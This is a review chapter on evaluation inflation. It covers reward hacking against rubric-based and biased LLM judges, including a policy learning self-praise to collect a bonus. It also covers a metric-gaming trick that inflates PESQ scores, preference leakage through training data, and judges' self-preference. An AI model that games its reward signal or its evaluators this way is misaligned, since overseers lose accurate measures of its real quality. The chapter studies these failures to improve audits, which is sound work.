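| Quality | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
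| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average answer had also grown from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

The rubrics offer a likely explanation. Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to classify 12,956 rubric items from 500 questions. Items that reward an answer for including something, such as three symptoms or advice to see a doctor, carried 90.2 percent of the weight. Items that require an answer to be free of errors or unwanted content carried 8.6 percent. During training, the policy went from meeting 27.6 percent of the first kind to meeting 42.5 percent, while its share of the second kind fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. Rubric writers can easily list facts that belong in an answer, but they can't list every way an answer can mislead or ramble.

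In personnel psychology terms, the weak judge's wrong credits resemble criterion contamination, because the score rose for something other than meeting the requirements. The rubric's fault is closer to criterion deficiency, because it left out much of what makes an answer good. It is also partly criterion distortion, because the rubric mentioned errors but gave them little weight.

The rubric's deficiency inflated the gain here because training made the policy worse at what the rubric neglected, conciseness and accuracy. If training had left them unchanged, omitting them from the score would not have affected the comparison. A better judge only partly solves this problem. Replacing the weak judge with the strong one roughly halved the 2.26-point drop in overall rating in medicine and reduced the drop in science from 1.65 to 0.31 points, but the judges still preferred the base model in both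 subjects.

### How far to trust the panel

Mahmoud and colleagues compared the models' verdicts on individual rubric items with about 3,200 pass-or-fail labels per subject from medical and science experts. The panel models scored between 79 and 81 on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that weights passes and fails equally. The strong training judge scored 80, and the weak one scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. Since the panel was no better than the strong judge and only a few points better than the weak one, some of the credit counted as wrong in the exploitation rate may reflect the panel's own errors. The experts had graded answers from older GPT-4 models to different questions, so nobody has checked the panel on the answers that training produced.

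The comparison without a rubric has no human check, and its instructions favored shorter answers. They told the judges to rate conciseness and to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter answer with none. They also scored factual correctness by the number of false claims, so an answer with twice as many claims and the same error rate would get a worse mark. The trained policy's errors seem to have increased mainly with its number of claims. When its answers to a question met more of the items that reward content, they also tended to contain more wrong claims, but the share of claims that were wrong stayed about the same. The 78.4 percent figure therefore depends partly on how much the instructions emphasized brevity, though a patient might well prefer the shorter answer.

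Results were much closer on HealthBench questions, where the judges without a rubric preferred the base model in about 57 percent of non-tied cases and its overall rating was only 0.24 points higher. The trained model scored higher on the physicians' rubrics. Avoiding errors and unwanted content accounts for 22.5 percent of the weight in these rubrics, which may partly explain why the two methods disagreed less.

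Each of the main runs used a single random seed, so repeating the training could give different results. The evidence about rubric weights is correlational. Showing that the missing penalties caused the decline would require adding them and training the policy again.

### Adding a bias on purpose

A real judge has many biases, which makes it hard to say which one a policy has exploited. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by adding known biases to a judge. They added a bonus of 0.5 to an ordinary rubric score whenever a second judge found a chosen feature in the answer. The feature was certain words, a fixed format, blessing phrases or self-praise. They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with each bonus on health conversations and instruction following, and tracked the score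 with and without the bonus.

In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to collect the bonus, so the full score kept rising while the score without the bonus fell or stalled. On HealthBench, training without an added bias raised the policy's score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. Only the bonus differed between these runs, so it must explain the loss, apart from chance variation. The bonuses for certain words and for blessing phrases did less harm. With them the policy still improved, to 44.4 and 43.2 respectively, but by less than it did without the bias.

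The policy started exploiting the bonus between steps 68 and 478, depending on the run. It started sooner when the feature already tended to appear in good answers, probably because training reinforced the feature along with the quality. If that explanation is right, length should be among the first biases a policy finds in a real judge, since longer answers are often better up to a point. In the two remaining runs, the policy never learned to collect the bonus, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the features appeared too rarely in its answers for it to discover them.

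### A test with human listeners

These audits all used language models as graders, but an older case from audio engineering used people. Speech enhancement software removes noise from recordings, and its developers usually evaluate it with PESQ, a formula standardized in 2001. PESQ predicts how listeners would rate a processed recording by comparing it with a clean one. It is quick and cheap, and researchers had begun to train their systems to maximize it.

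de Oliveira, Welker and colleagues (2024), in *The PESQetarian*, trained a neural network to do nothing else. It raised the average PESQ score from 1.97 for the noisy recordings to 3.82, high enough to pass for a record on that benchmark. The same network with a conventional training goal, matching the clean signal as closely as possible, scored 2.78. Then ten audio experts listened to samples without knowing which system had produced them. They rated the PESQ-trained network's output worst of all, below the noisy recordings it was supposed to improve, and they liked the conventional version better than the noise. The PESQ-trained network had been adding high-pitched artifacts that PESQ hardly penalized.

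POLQA, the official successor to PESQ, would have revealed the problem. It rated the noisy recordings at 3.11 and the network's output at 1.46. But some other common measures would not have. A standard estimate of intelligibility rose from 0.79 to 0.84, and speech-recognition software made about as many mistakes as before. The words were still clear, and only the sound was unpleasant. These measures were not useful checks on sound quality, even though they differed from the one the network was optimized for.

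de Oliveira and colleagues trained another network to get a high PESQ score while distorting the signal as much as possible, and it learned to put a loud click at the start of each recording. They then tried the trick by hand. Replacing only the first sample of each noisy recording with the value 666, and removing no noise at all, gave a PESQ score of 3.46. This would have been fourth place on the public leaderboard in June 2024. PESQ matches the loudness of the two recordings before comparing them, and a single huge value upsets that step so badly that the remaining differences look small. The researchers could repair this flaw in their version of the formula, but the first network had found a different one.

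### Gains that held

Other policies have improved on independent measures as well as on their judge's scores. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) used mathematics problems, whose answers can be checked against a key. The judge was given each solution without the correct answer and estimated the probability that the final answer was right. It was calibrated on 1,024 labelled solutions from other models so that, for example, about 80 percent of the answers it rated at 0.8 should be correct. The policy was Qwen3-1.7B, tested on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems.

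| Reward during training | Accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Ordinary judge built on the same underlying model | 75.5% |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

The random reward is an important control because random rewards can raise accuracy on their own. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic checkers, describes an experiment in which they raised another Qwen model's accuracy on the same test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Researchers still disagree about why. The model may have already seen the test problems, since it could complete more than half of them from a partial statement. In Agnihotri and Kapoor's experiment, the random reward produced almost no gain, so most of the 4.6-point improvement must have come from the judge's verdicts.

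The calibrated judge did not overstate the improvement either. Its average reward stayed between four and six points below the policy's true accuracy throughout training, so the error nearly canceled out when the gain was calculated. The policy's solutions became about a quarter longer, but this is not proof of inflation, because the solutions of the policy trained with the answer key lengthened by about as much.

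The result rests on one training run per reward, each only 100 steps long. Agnihotri and Kapoor work for the company that built the judge. The ordinary judge came within 1.3 points of the calibrated one, a difference they call unresolved, so calibration may not explain why the gain was real. The calibrated judge did less well on problems that the base model usually failed. It gave answers an average probability of 0.28 when only 17 percent were correct, and the policy reached 74.1 percent on MATH500, compared with 75.3 percent for training with the answer key. Even then, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted did not grow during training.

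*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model to rewrite users' questions so that a search system finds better documents. The researchers had no answer key for the rewrites. Experts at the investment firm Vanguard graded about 100 rewritten questions and explained their grades. The researchers turned the explanations into a four-item rubric and compared its scores with expert grades before using it. The reward combined the rubric score with an automatic check of whether the retrieved passages contained a known correct answer.

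On 9,000 general-knowledge questions, searching with the original wording put a correct passage in the top three results 71.91 percent of the time. Training on the automatic check alone gave 71.94 percent, and adding the rubric raised this to as much as 74.00 percent. This measure overlaps with the automatic check in the reward, but the overlap probably doesn't explain the gain, because training on that check alone barely changed the result.

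Bansal and colleagues also had a separate model write answers from the retrieved passages, and two outside judges graded these answers against the correct ones without seeing the rubric. The average grade rose from 0.743 to 0.755 on a scale from 0 to 1. The increase is small, and it is measured against the policy trained on the automatic check, not the untrained system. However, this audit is harder to game than most because the outside judges never saw the rewritten questions. Wording that scored well with the training judge could raise these grades only if it led to better passages.

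### What separates the two groups

The judge's accuracy is one difference. When Mahmoud and colleagues changed only the judge, the exploitation rate fell sharply. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar result, in which judges that were at most 81 percent accurate left a policy worse than it started, while judges that were at least 92 percent accurate improved it. These figures cannot be a general threshold, because the weak science judge agreed with the panel on only 76 percent of items, yet its policy still got somewhat better at meeting the rubrics by the panel's count.

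Gupta and Joshi conclude that the number of errors a checker makes matters less than whether the policy can learn to trigger them. In experiments they describe, Egashira and colleagues trained policies on arithmetic problems with a deliberately faulty checker. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", the policy's accuracy was 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent for a policy trained with a correct checker. When this fault occurred only half the time, the policy did not exploit it. In another study Gupta and Joshi review, faulty tests for computer code raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on separate tests by only 0.20. The amount of bad code that passed the faulty tests did not grow over 800 steps, apparently because the policy had no way to produce it on purpose.

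On this account, the weak judge in the medical runs was bad to train against because its mistakes were so easy to trigger. A policy can always mention a topic without making the required point, or add another paragraph. The judge of mathematical solutions checked only whether the final answer was right, and a longer solution didn't make a wrong answer any better. But a narrow criterion isn't enough to prevent judge hacking. The judges in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* also checked for correct mathematical answers, and their acceptance rate rose as accuracy fell. Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge was about 15 times the size of its policy, and the training run was short. Either fact could explain the better outcome.

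The evidence for any of these explanations comes from a narrow range of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. The policies rarely had more than 32 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models in use.

### The results side by side

Few studies report inflation as a share of the gain. Gupta and Joshi include one that does. In that study, a policy trained against a reward model for reasoning steps lost 43 percent of its gain in reward when researchers rephrased its answers, so that part of the gain had depended on wording. The other studies use different scales, baselines and kinds of audit, so averaging the table's rows would not give a typical rate of inflation.

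| Study and run | Measured gain | Audited gain | Type of audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahmoud and colleagues, weak medical judge | Judge's score rose almost to the end | 0.246 to 0.360, after a peak of 0.379 | Three-model panel with the same rubrics |
| Mahmoud and colleagues, strong medical judge | Trained model preferred on 85.8% of questions | Base model preferred on 78.4% | The same panel without rubrics |
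| *Rubric Dropout*, medical | Judge's score rose to 72% | Peaked at 31.2%, then averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600 | Stronger judge from another company |
| Wang and colleagues, self-praise bonus | Score with the bonus kept rising | 42.8 to 36.1 (47.4 without the bonus) | HealthBench |
| Reasoning-step reward model, in Gupta and Joshi | Full gain in reward | 57% of the gain remained | Same scorer on rephrased answers |
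| de Oliveira and colleagues | PESQ 1.97 to 3.82 | Rated below the noisy recordings | Ten expert listeners |
| Agnihotri and Kapoor | Judge's score rose in step with true accuracy | 72.2% to 76.8% | Answer key, with a random-reward control |
| Bansal and colleagues | Correct passage in top three, 71.94% to 74.00% | 0.743 to 0.755 | Two outside judges with the correct answers |

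## Can a judge's preferences leak in through training data alone?

A judge can give a model inflated grades even if it scored nothing during training. Suppose the household-finance team stops using a judge as its reward model and instead uses a large language model to write 30,000 sample answers. It trains its own small model to imitate them, a method called *supervised fine-tuning*, and then has the same large model grade the small one. This training doesn't optimize a score, so the selection effects described earlier are absent. But the small model now writes like its judge, and if the judge rates that style higher than people do, the grade will be too high.

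Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, gave this effect its name and measured it. They call the model that learns from the sample answers the student, and the model that writes them the generator. The arrangement is common. Three well-known benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2.0, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, used GPT-4 as their judge and also ranked models such as Vicuna and Alpaca, which had learned from the outputs of GPT models. (Filtering training data with a metric can have a similar effect, which the next section covers.)

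### How a generator can be related to its judge

Li and colleagues distinguish three relationships:

- Same model. One model writes the training text and later judges the student.
- Inheritance. Developers built one of the two from the other, either by fine-tuning it or by training a new model on its outputs. The judge can be the ancestor or the descendant.
- Same family. The generator and the judge are different versions or sizes from one developer.

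They define leakage as a related judge scoring the student higher than an equally skilled, unrelated judge would, because the student has picked up features the related judge favors, such as style or format.

### Measuring the leak

GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and LLaMA 3.3 70B served as both generators and judges. Each answered the same 30,000 prompts. Li and colleagues then trained three copies of Mistral-7B, one on each set of answers, and did the same with Qwen-2.5-14B. They used versions of Mistral and Qwen that had not been trained to follow instructions, since that training might have included text from other language models.

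The judges then compared pairs of students built on the same base model. Both students in each pair answered the 500 questions in Arena-Hard and the 805 in AlpacaEval 2.0, and each judge picked the better answer to each question. A student's *win rate* is the share of comparisons it wins.

Call the students A and B and their generators G and H. Let W(A, G) be A's win rate when G is the judge, and let M(A) be the average of A's win rates under G and H. The *preference leakage score* is

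½ · [ (W(A, G) − M(A)) / M(A) + (W(B, H) − M(B)) / M(B) ]

Suppose A wins 60 percent of the time when G judges and 40 percent when H judges, for an average of 50 percent. A's win rate under G, its own generator, is 10 points above that average, or 20 percent higher in relative terms. If there are no ties, B wins 60 percent under H and 40 percent under G, so its win rate under its own generator is also 20 percent above its average. The score is the average of these two relative differences, which is 20 percent.

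For evenly matched students and no ties, the score equals the gap, in percentage points, between a student's win rates under the two judges. The same gap produces a higher score when one student is much stronger. If A won 95 percent under G and 75 percent under H, the gap would be 20 points, but the score would be 39 percent. Scores for different pairs are therefore not strictly comparable.

The table gives the average score over the two benchmarks. Li and colleagues added the Claude pairs in a later experiment.

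| Generators, also acting as judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| LLaMA 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| LLaMA 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −3.5% | 0.9% |

The effect depends heavily on which models are involved. Every pair that includes Gemini has a clearly positive score, and all the pairs with near-zero scores include LLaMA. The effect also depends on the judge's instructions. Three repetitions of the experiment gave nearly identical scores, but on Arena-Hard, rewording the judge's prompt raised the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 28.7 to 38.7 percent.

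### What strengthens or weakens it

Li and colleagues ran most of their follow-up tests on the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, a pair with strong leakage. The results therefore show how a large effect varies, and an average pair would probably show less leakage.

| Relationship between generator and judge | Average score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts reused | 19.3% |
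| Inheritance, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

In the inheritance tests, the first students wrote the training text for a second generation, which GPT-4o and Gemini judged. The preference was almost as strong after passing through the intermediate model. A team could therefore train on text from an open model without knowing that the model had learned from the judge.

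The low score for different series is harder to interpret because the judges there, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, are older and weaker than the generators. Weak judges choose more randomly, and a judge that chose entirely at random would show no favoritism. The drop may therefore partly reflect poor judging and not just a more distant relationship.

Mixing in other training data reduces the leakage. When the researchers replaced part of the generator's text with human-written answers or with text from many other models, the score fell roughly in line with the generator's share. They found no threshold below which the leakage disappeared.

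How the student learns also matters. Supervised fine-tuning gave a score of 23.6 percent, while putting four sample answers in the prompt, with no training, gave −2.7 percent. Direct preference optimization, one of the direct alignment methods mentioned earlier, gave 5.2 percent. For this method, the generators compared pairs of answers and the student trained on their verdicts. The judges' preferences therefore steered the training, but they leaked less than when the student copied the judges' prose. This test was a single round on a fixed set of comparisons, so it gives little reason to expect the same result from the long reinforcement learning runs in the previous section.

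Smaller students tended to have higher scores, though the trend was weak. Among LLaMA 3 students, the average fell from 26.8 percent at 1 billion parameters to 23.4 percent at 8 billion. Among Qwen-2.5 students, it peaked at 35.4 percent for the 3-billion-parameter model, not the smallest one. Li and colleagues suggest that small models mostly learn features that recur often, such as format.

Leakage was lowest on math questions and higher on writing and programming. That makes sense if style is the cause, since a judge's taste matters less when a question has a definite right answer.

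### What the student picks up

When asked whether an answer came from one of their own students (models trained on data the judge had generated), the judges were right between 41 and 53 percent of the time, no better than guessing. But the answers did contain detectable traces of the generator. A small text classifier could tell which of the three generators had produced a student's training data with 82.4 percent accuracy, where guessing would give about 33 percent.

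To find out which features made up the mark, Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers, removing one kind of feature at a time while keeping the meaning. For the GPT-4o and Gemini students, the score fell from 17.5 percent to 9.0 percent when style was removed, 9.8 percent when format was removed, and 11.2 percent when only the wording was changed. For the LLaMA and Gemini students, removing style or format lowered the score from 18.8 to about 14.5 percent, but changing the wording made almost no difference.

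Style and format therefore appear to account for some of the judge's preference, but much of it remained after each rewrite. The rewriting itself may also have caused some of the reduction, because a single model rewrote both students' answers and could have made them more alike.

### What the score leaves out

Leakage is defined by comparison with an unrelated judge of equal skill. The experiment instead uses the model that generated the other student's training data, so the comparison judge is also related to one of the students being judged. The score shows that the two judges disagree in a direction that favors their own students, but not which judge is wrong.

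Take the invented case again, where A wins 60 percent under G and 40 percent under H. The leakage score is 20 percent however often people would prefer A, but the inflation in G's result depends on that rate. If people would prefer A half the time, each judge overstates its own student's win rate by 10 points. If they would prefer A 60 percent of the time, G's result is correct and all the error is in H's. If they would prefer A 70 percent of the time, G understates its own student's win rate by 10 points.

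A score near zero is just as ambiguous, because GPT-4o and LLaMA may each judge the other's student fairly, or they may share a preference that people don't have. If both overrate long answers, that error cancels out of the score but remains in the win rates.

Li and colleagues had three annotators compare the students' answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions and used the majority verdict as the reference. Gemini favored its students most, followed by GPT-4o and then LLaMA, which fits the pattern in the table of pairs. However, a win rate from 100 questions has a standard error of about 5 points, so this check is better evidence for the order of the biases than for their sizes.

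They also collected comparisons that people had already labelled, in which at least one answer came from a GPT-4 student such as Vicuna or Alpaca. GPT-4 was the judge. Its *error bias* is the rate at which it wrongly chose the favored side, minus the rate at which it wrongly rejected it. This came to 17.8 points, and most attempts to reduce it failed:

| Change to the judging | Error bias |
|---|---|
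| None | 17.8 |
| Warn the judge against favoritism | 18.3 |
| Ask for step-by-step reasoning | 15.6 |
| Paraphrase before judging | 18.7 |
| Apply one overall correction | 20.7 |
| Apply a correction estimated from similar cases | 7.3 |

The last method works best, but it needs extra data to estimate the bias (a later section discusses correction with human labels). The paper's appendix describes each comparison as being between a GPT-4 answer and a student's answer. If that is right, the 17.8 points may include GPT-4's preference for its own writing as well as leakage.

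The evidence from public leaderboards is weak. Three Vicuna models ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 was the judge, than on LMArena, where people vote. In a comparison of about 40 models, a shift that small could have many causes.

A test with newer models found no consistent leakage. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to coach trainee dental hygienists, using sample feedback written by Claude Sonnet 5. The judges included Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. If the Claude judge favored Claude-like writing, its scores should have risen relative to GPT-6.1 Sol's as the small models trained on more of Claude's text. That did not happen consistently in both models. But even the smallest training set contained 900 Claude examples, so the test could have missed a preference that had fully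 developed by then. The study also had no dental expert grade the answers.

### Do judges favor their own answers?

Preference leakage is an indirect form of *self-preference*, a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs above others that people consider equally good. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) did much to start the debate about self-preference with *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 compare summaries of news articles, and found that each tended to prefer its own. They argued that this was bias, using reasoning much like that behind the leakage score. If GPT-4 prefers its own summaries to GPT-3.5's 70 percent of the time, and GPT-3.5 prefers its own 50 percent of the time, the two rates add up to more than 100 percent, so at least one judge must be overrating itself.

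Researchers suspected that judges favor their own text because they recognize it. GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from those of people and other models with 73.5 percent accuracy. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to change how well they recognized their own text, self-preference rose and fell roughly in proportion. The researchers caution that this correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes self-preference. Leakage seems not to require recognition, since Li's judges were poor at identifying their student models.

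A strong model might also prefer its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this on mathematics, factual questions and code, where the right answer is known. The tests used pairs in which exactly one answer was correct. When the largest Qwen and Llama judges chose their own answer on mathematics problems, that answer was correct about 95 to 97 percent of the time.

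A model that is right in 96 of 100 such cases would reach 96 percent by always voting for itself, so the cases where the judge's own answer was wrong are more informative. In mathematics, the largest Qwen model still chose its own answer in 86 percent of those cases. Stronger models were wrong less often, but when they were wrong, they were more likely to choose their own answer.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) object in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that this test lacks a control. A question is probably hard for a judge that got it wrong, so the judge might accept any model's wrong answer to it. They replaced the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, and measured how much less often the judge voted for the replacement.

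Over 37,448 comparisons, this control accounted for an average of 89.6 percent of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured. About half of the individual results lost statistical significance. In the summarization test that Panickssery and colleagues had used, the effect reversed, and GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were less likely to vote for their own inferior summaries than for another model's. GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior, so these results depend on its judgment. Roytburg and colleagues still found some self-preference, especially in larger Qwen models.

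Their control is the right one for comparing two systems, because a judge skews the comparison only when it inflates one system's scores more than the other's.

In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) built a similar control into a study of rubric grading. They took rubric items that an answer had failed according to a programmatic check, and counted how often each judge marked them as passed. They then divided each judge's rate for its own answers by its rate for answers from unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

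When the items were simple instructions such as avoiding commas, most ratios were slightly above 1, and only two of the twelve were clearly above 1. On tests of computer code, GPT-5's ratio was about 20. Its verdicts there were 97 percent correct, but it was far more likely to make mistakes on its own code. Difficulty explained only part of this. When Pombal and colleagues grouped the code by how hard it was to judge, GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three groups and fell to zero in the easiest. GPT-5 also favored another OpenAI model, with a ratio of about 12.

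On HealthBench, the medical test from the previous section, GPT-5 gave itself a bonus of more than 4 points out of 100, and a small Gemma model gave itself nearly 11. The Llama and Claude judges showed no self-preference there. These figures are less certain than the ones for code, because a majority vote of five language models stood in for the correct verdicts.

Current models still rank their own answers higher than other models do. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models from four developers, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers without being told who wrote them. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven judges placed it, and all eight models showed this pattern.

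Comparing ranks for the same answer rules out the possibility that some models just write better answers, but it doesn't show that the favorable rank is wrong. A model that has learned a fact the others missed will include it in its own answer and give credit for it when judging, and the same is true of a model that has learned a medical myth. Ansari and colleagues had no human verdicts, so they couldn't tell which was happening.

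*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, uses human labels to measure how much more a judge prefers a related model's answers than people do. It then subtracts the same excess for six control judges. The result was positive for most pairs of related models. The subtraction isolates favoritism toward related models, but it also removes any mistake that all the judges share, so the excess before subtraction is more useful for estimating inflation.

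A model can also rank higher as a judge when it generates the test conversations. *RankJudge* (2026) ranks 21 judges by how well they compare conversations generated by a language model. When Claude Opus 4.7 replaced GPT-5.5 as the generator, Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third place and GPT-5.5 fell from second to seventh, while the other judges' ranks barely changed.

### Favoritism before and after training

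Self-preference mainly distorts comparisons between different models. If a judge overrates a related model by a constant amount, the error cancels out when measuring that model's gain. Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) give a possible example in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*. They improved the instructions of a research agent built on GPT-5.4, using other OpenAI models as judges. In a small comparison with human labels, the OpenAI judges were more lenient than Claude Opus 4.8. Yet when Claude rescored 12 tasks, the gain was 0.129, compared with 0.069 under the OpenAI judges. Twelve tasks are too few to show that the true gain was larger, but there is no sign that the judges' favoritism toward OpenAI models produced the gain.

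Preference leakage is less likely to cancel out when scores from before and after training are compared. The finance team's small model writes like the judge only after training, so the judge's preference for its own style raises only the second score and inflates the measured gain. Li and colleagues compared students with one another, not with their untrained base models, so their scores don't measure that inflation.

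## Does evaluating with a different model remove the problem?

Evaluating with a different model removes only the inflation caused by errors the two models don't share. Suppose the household-finance team trains against one developer's judge and reports grades from another's. If only the first judge overrates confident-sounding answers, that error no longer inflates the reported grades. But if both judges overrate long answers, the longer answers the policy learned to write still raise its grades, even though the second judge wasn't used in training.

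### Adding a second scorer

The earlier model of best-of-n selection had one scorer, with reward R = Q + a. Now let a second scorer, which plays no part in the selection, give each answer the evaluation score

E = Q + b

where b is its own error. As before, everything is normally distributed and neither error depends on quality. The two errors have a correlation of ρ with each other. If ρ is 0, the first scorer's error on an answer gives no information about the second's. If ρ is 1, the two scorers overrate and underrate the same answers in the same proportions.

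The winning answer's reward is still k·sd(R) on average. To get its average evaluation score, multiply that by the slope of E on R, which is Cov(E, R)/var(R). The covariance of Q + b with Q + a is var(Q) plus the covariance of the two errors, so

gain in E = k·(var(Q) + ρ·sd(a)·sd(b))/sd(R)

The var(Q) term is the real gain in quality, and the ρ term is the inflation that remains after changing the scorer. With all variances equal to 1 and n = 100, the reward rises by 3.55 and quality by 1.77, as in the earlier example. If ρ is 0.6, E rises by 2.84.

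| Correlation of the errors (ρ) | Gain in E | Inflation left in E | Gap between the gains in R and E | Gap as a share of the inflation in R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.77 | 0 | 1.77 | 100% |
| 0.3 | 2.31 | 0.53 | 1.24 | 70% |
| 0.6 | 2.84 | 1.06 | 0.71 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 3.37 | 1.60 | 0.18 | 10% |
| 1 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 0 | 0% |

A team can see both scores but not the quality, so it might use the gap between them to estimate the inflation. When the two errors are equally large, the gap shows only a share 1 − ρ of the inflation. At a ρ of 0.6, it shows 40 percent and misses the 60 percent that is present in both scores. A small gap can therefore mean either that there was little inflation or that the scorers share most of their errors. The second scorer is a clean audit measure only if its errors are unrelated to the reward model's.

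If the errors differ in size, the share becomes 1 − ρ·sd(b)/sd(a), which can be negative. For example, if the second scorer's errors are twice as large and ρ is still 0.6, E rises by 3.90, more than the reward does. The team would probably read this as strong confirmation, although quality rose by only 1.77. If ρ is negative, the second scorer tends to underrate the answers that the first overrates, which makes a real gain look too small.

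*When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026), a study of debt covenants in company filings, makes a similar point without assuming normal distributions. It splits each system's error into a part common to all the systems and a part specific to that system. Comparing the systems' outputs can reveal only the specific part, because the common part shifts every output in the same way.

### Evidence from translation

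Machine translation is a good place to test this because the field has many automatic metrics and researchers regularly pay people to check translations. In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) studied metric interference, the use of the same or related metrics to tune and evaluate a system. They compared two ways that a metric can influence a system.

In the first case, the metric filtered the training data. Small Gemma models were trained on 80,000 examples from a pool of 10 million, chosen either at random or by one of three neural metrics, CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX. On English-to-Chinese translation, each metric gave its highest score to the model trained on the data it had selected. CometKiwi, for example, gave 72.99 to the model trained on its own selection, 72.08 to the one trained on MetricX's, 68.54 to the one trained on xCOMET's and 67.79 to the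 one trained on random data. As with preference leakage, the metric affected the model only through the training text.

Filtering still improved scores on most of the metrics. The CometKiwi-filtered model also improved from 24.36 to 26.57 on chrF, which counts the character sequences that a translation shares with a human reference, so some of the improvement was probably real. The interference mainly made it hard to tell which filter was best.

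The distortion was greater when a metric selected among finished translations. A 7-billion-parameter model, Tower-v2, generated 20 candidates for each sentence. The metric scored each candidate against the others, which stood in for a human reference, and selected the one with the best average score. The next table compares the model's ordinary translations with those selected by COMET, another neural metric.

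| Evaluation metric | Ordinary translations | Selected by COMET |
|---|---|---|
| COMET | 87.22 | 88.38 |
| CometKiwi | 81.23 | 81.95 |
| xCOMET | 87.27 | 87.95 |
| MetricX (lower is better) | 1.40 | 1.30 |
| BLEURT | 72.89 | 72.55 |
| BLEU | 44.46 | 40.21 |
| chrF | 43.23 | 39.75 |

Without interference, a difference of more than one COMET point would mean that people preferred the higher-scoring system over 90 percent of the time. Scores on three related neural metrics also rose, but BLEURT, another neural metric, fell slightly, and the two overlap metrics, BLEU and chrF, fell sharply. In the other three language pairs tested, all the neural metrics agreed with one another. These scores alone can't show whether the translations got better.

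At WMT24, a public translation competition, one entrant used COMET to select the translations of a larger Tower-v2 model. The organizers' preliminary ranking used two other neural metrics, versions of MetricX and CometKiwi. It placed the system first in all 11 language pairs, but human raters did not rank it first in all of them.

Pombal and colleagues then checked whether any single metric would have compared this system with its rivals more accurately. On a measure of agreement with the human rankings where 1 is perfect, COMET scored 0.828, MetricX 0.822 and xCOMET 0.820. Replacing the metric that had selected the translations with a different one brought no improvement. (Their proposed correction, which combines several metrics, comes in a later section.)

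Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, generated 128 candidate translations of each source text with Gemini 1.0 Pro and used various metrics to select among them. Human raters then marked errors in the selected translations of 400 passages for each of six language pairs. Selecting by a single neural metric did not generally improve on the model's ordinary output. In four cases, the raters found the selected translations significantly worse, while other neural metrics scored them as significantly better. Each translation had only one rater, but the same person rated all versions of a given passage.

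In one example, MetricX and xCOMET both selected the same mistranslation of a Chinese sentence. In the original, a seller says that a package has not gone out yet and can ship in the afternoon, but in the translation, the seller doesn't have the item in stock. Both metrics scored this version above the correct ordinary translation, so using one to check the other would have missed the error. COMET and CometKiwi scored the mistranslation lower.

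### Metrics that err in the other direction

BLEU and chrF did not rise along with the neural metrics, but an earlier experiment suggests that they are not always safer audits, because they can penalize a system that a neural metric has improved. Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021), in *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, used BLEURT to choose among 1,000 candidate translations from English to German. BLEU fell from 34.3 to 25.4 and chrF from 62.5 to 57.7, but professional translators found fewer errors, and the average error score improved from 2.03 to 1.66. The translations chosen with BLEURT used less predictable wording, which was often better but shared fewer words with the reference.

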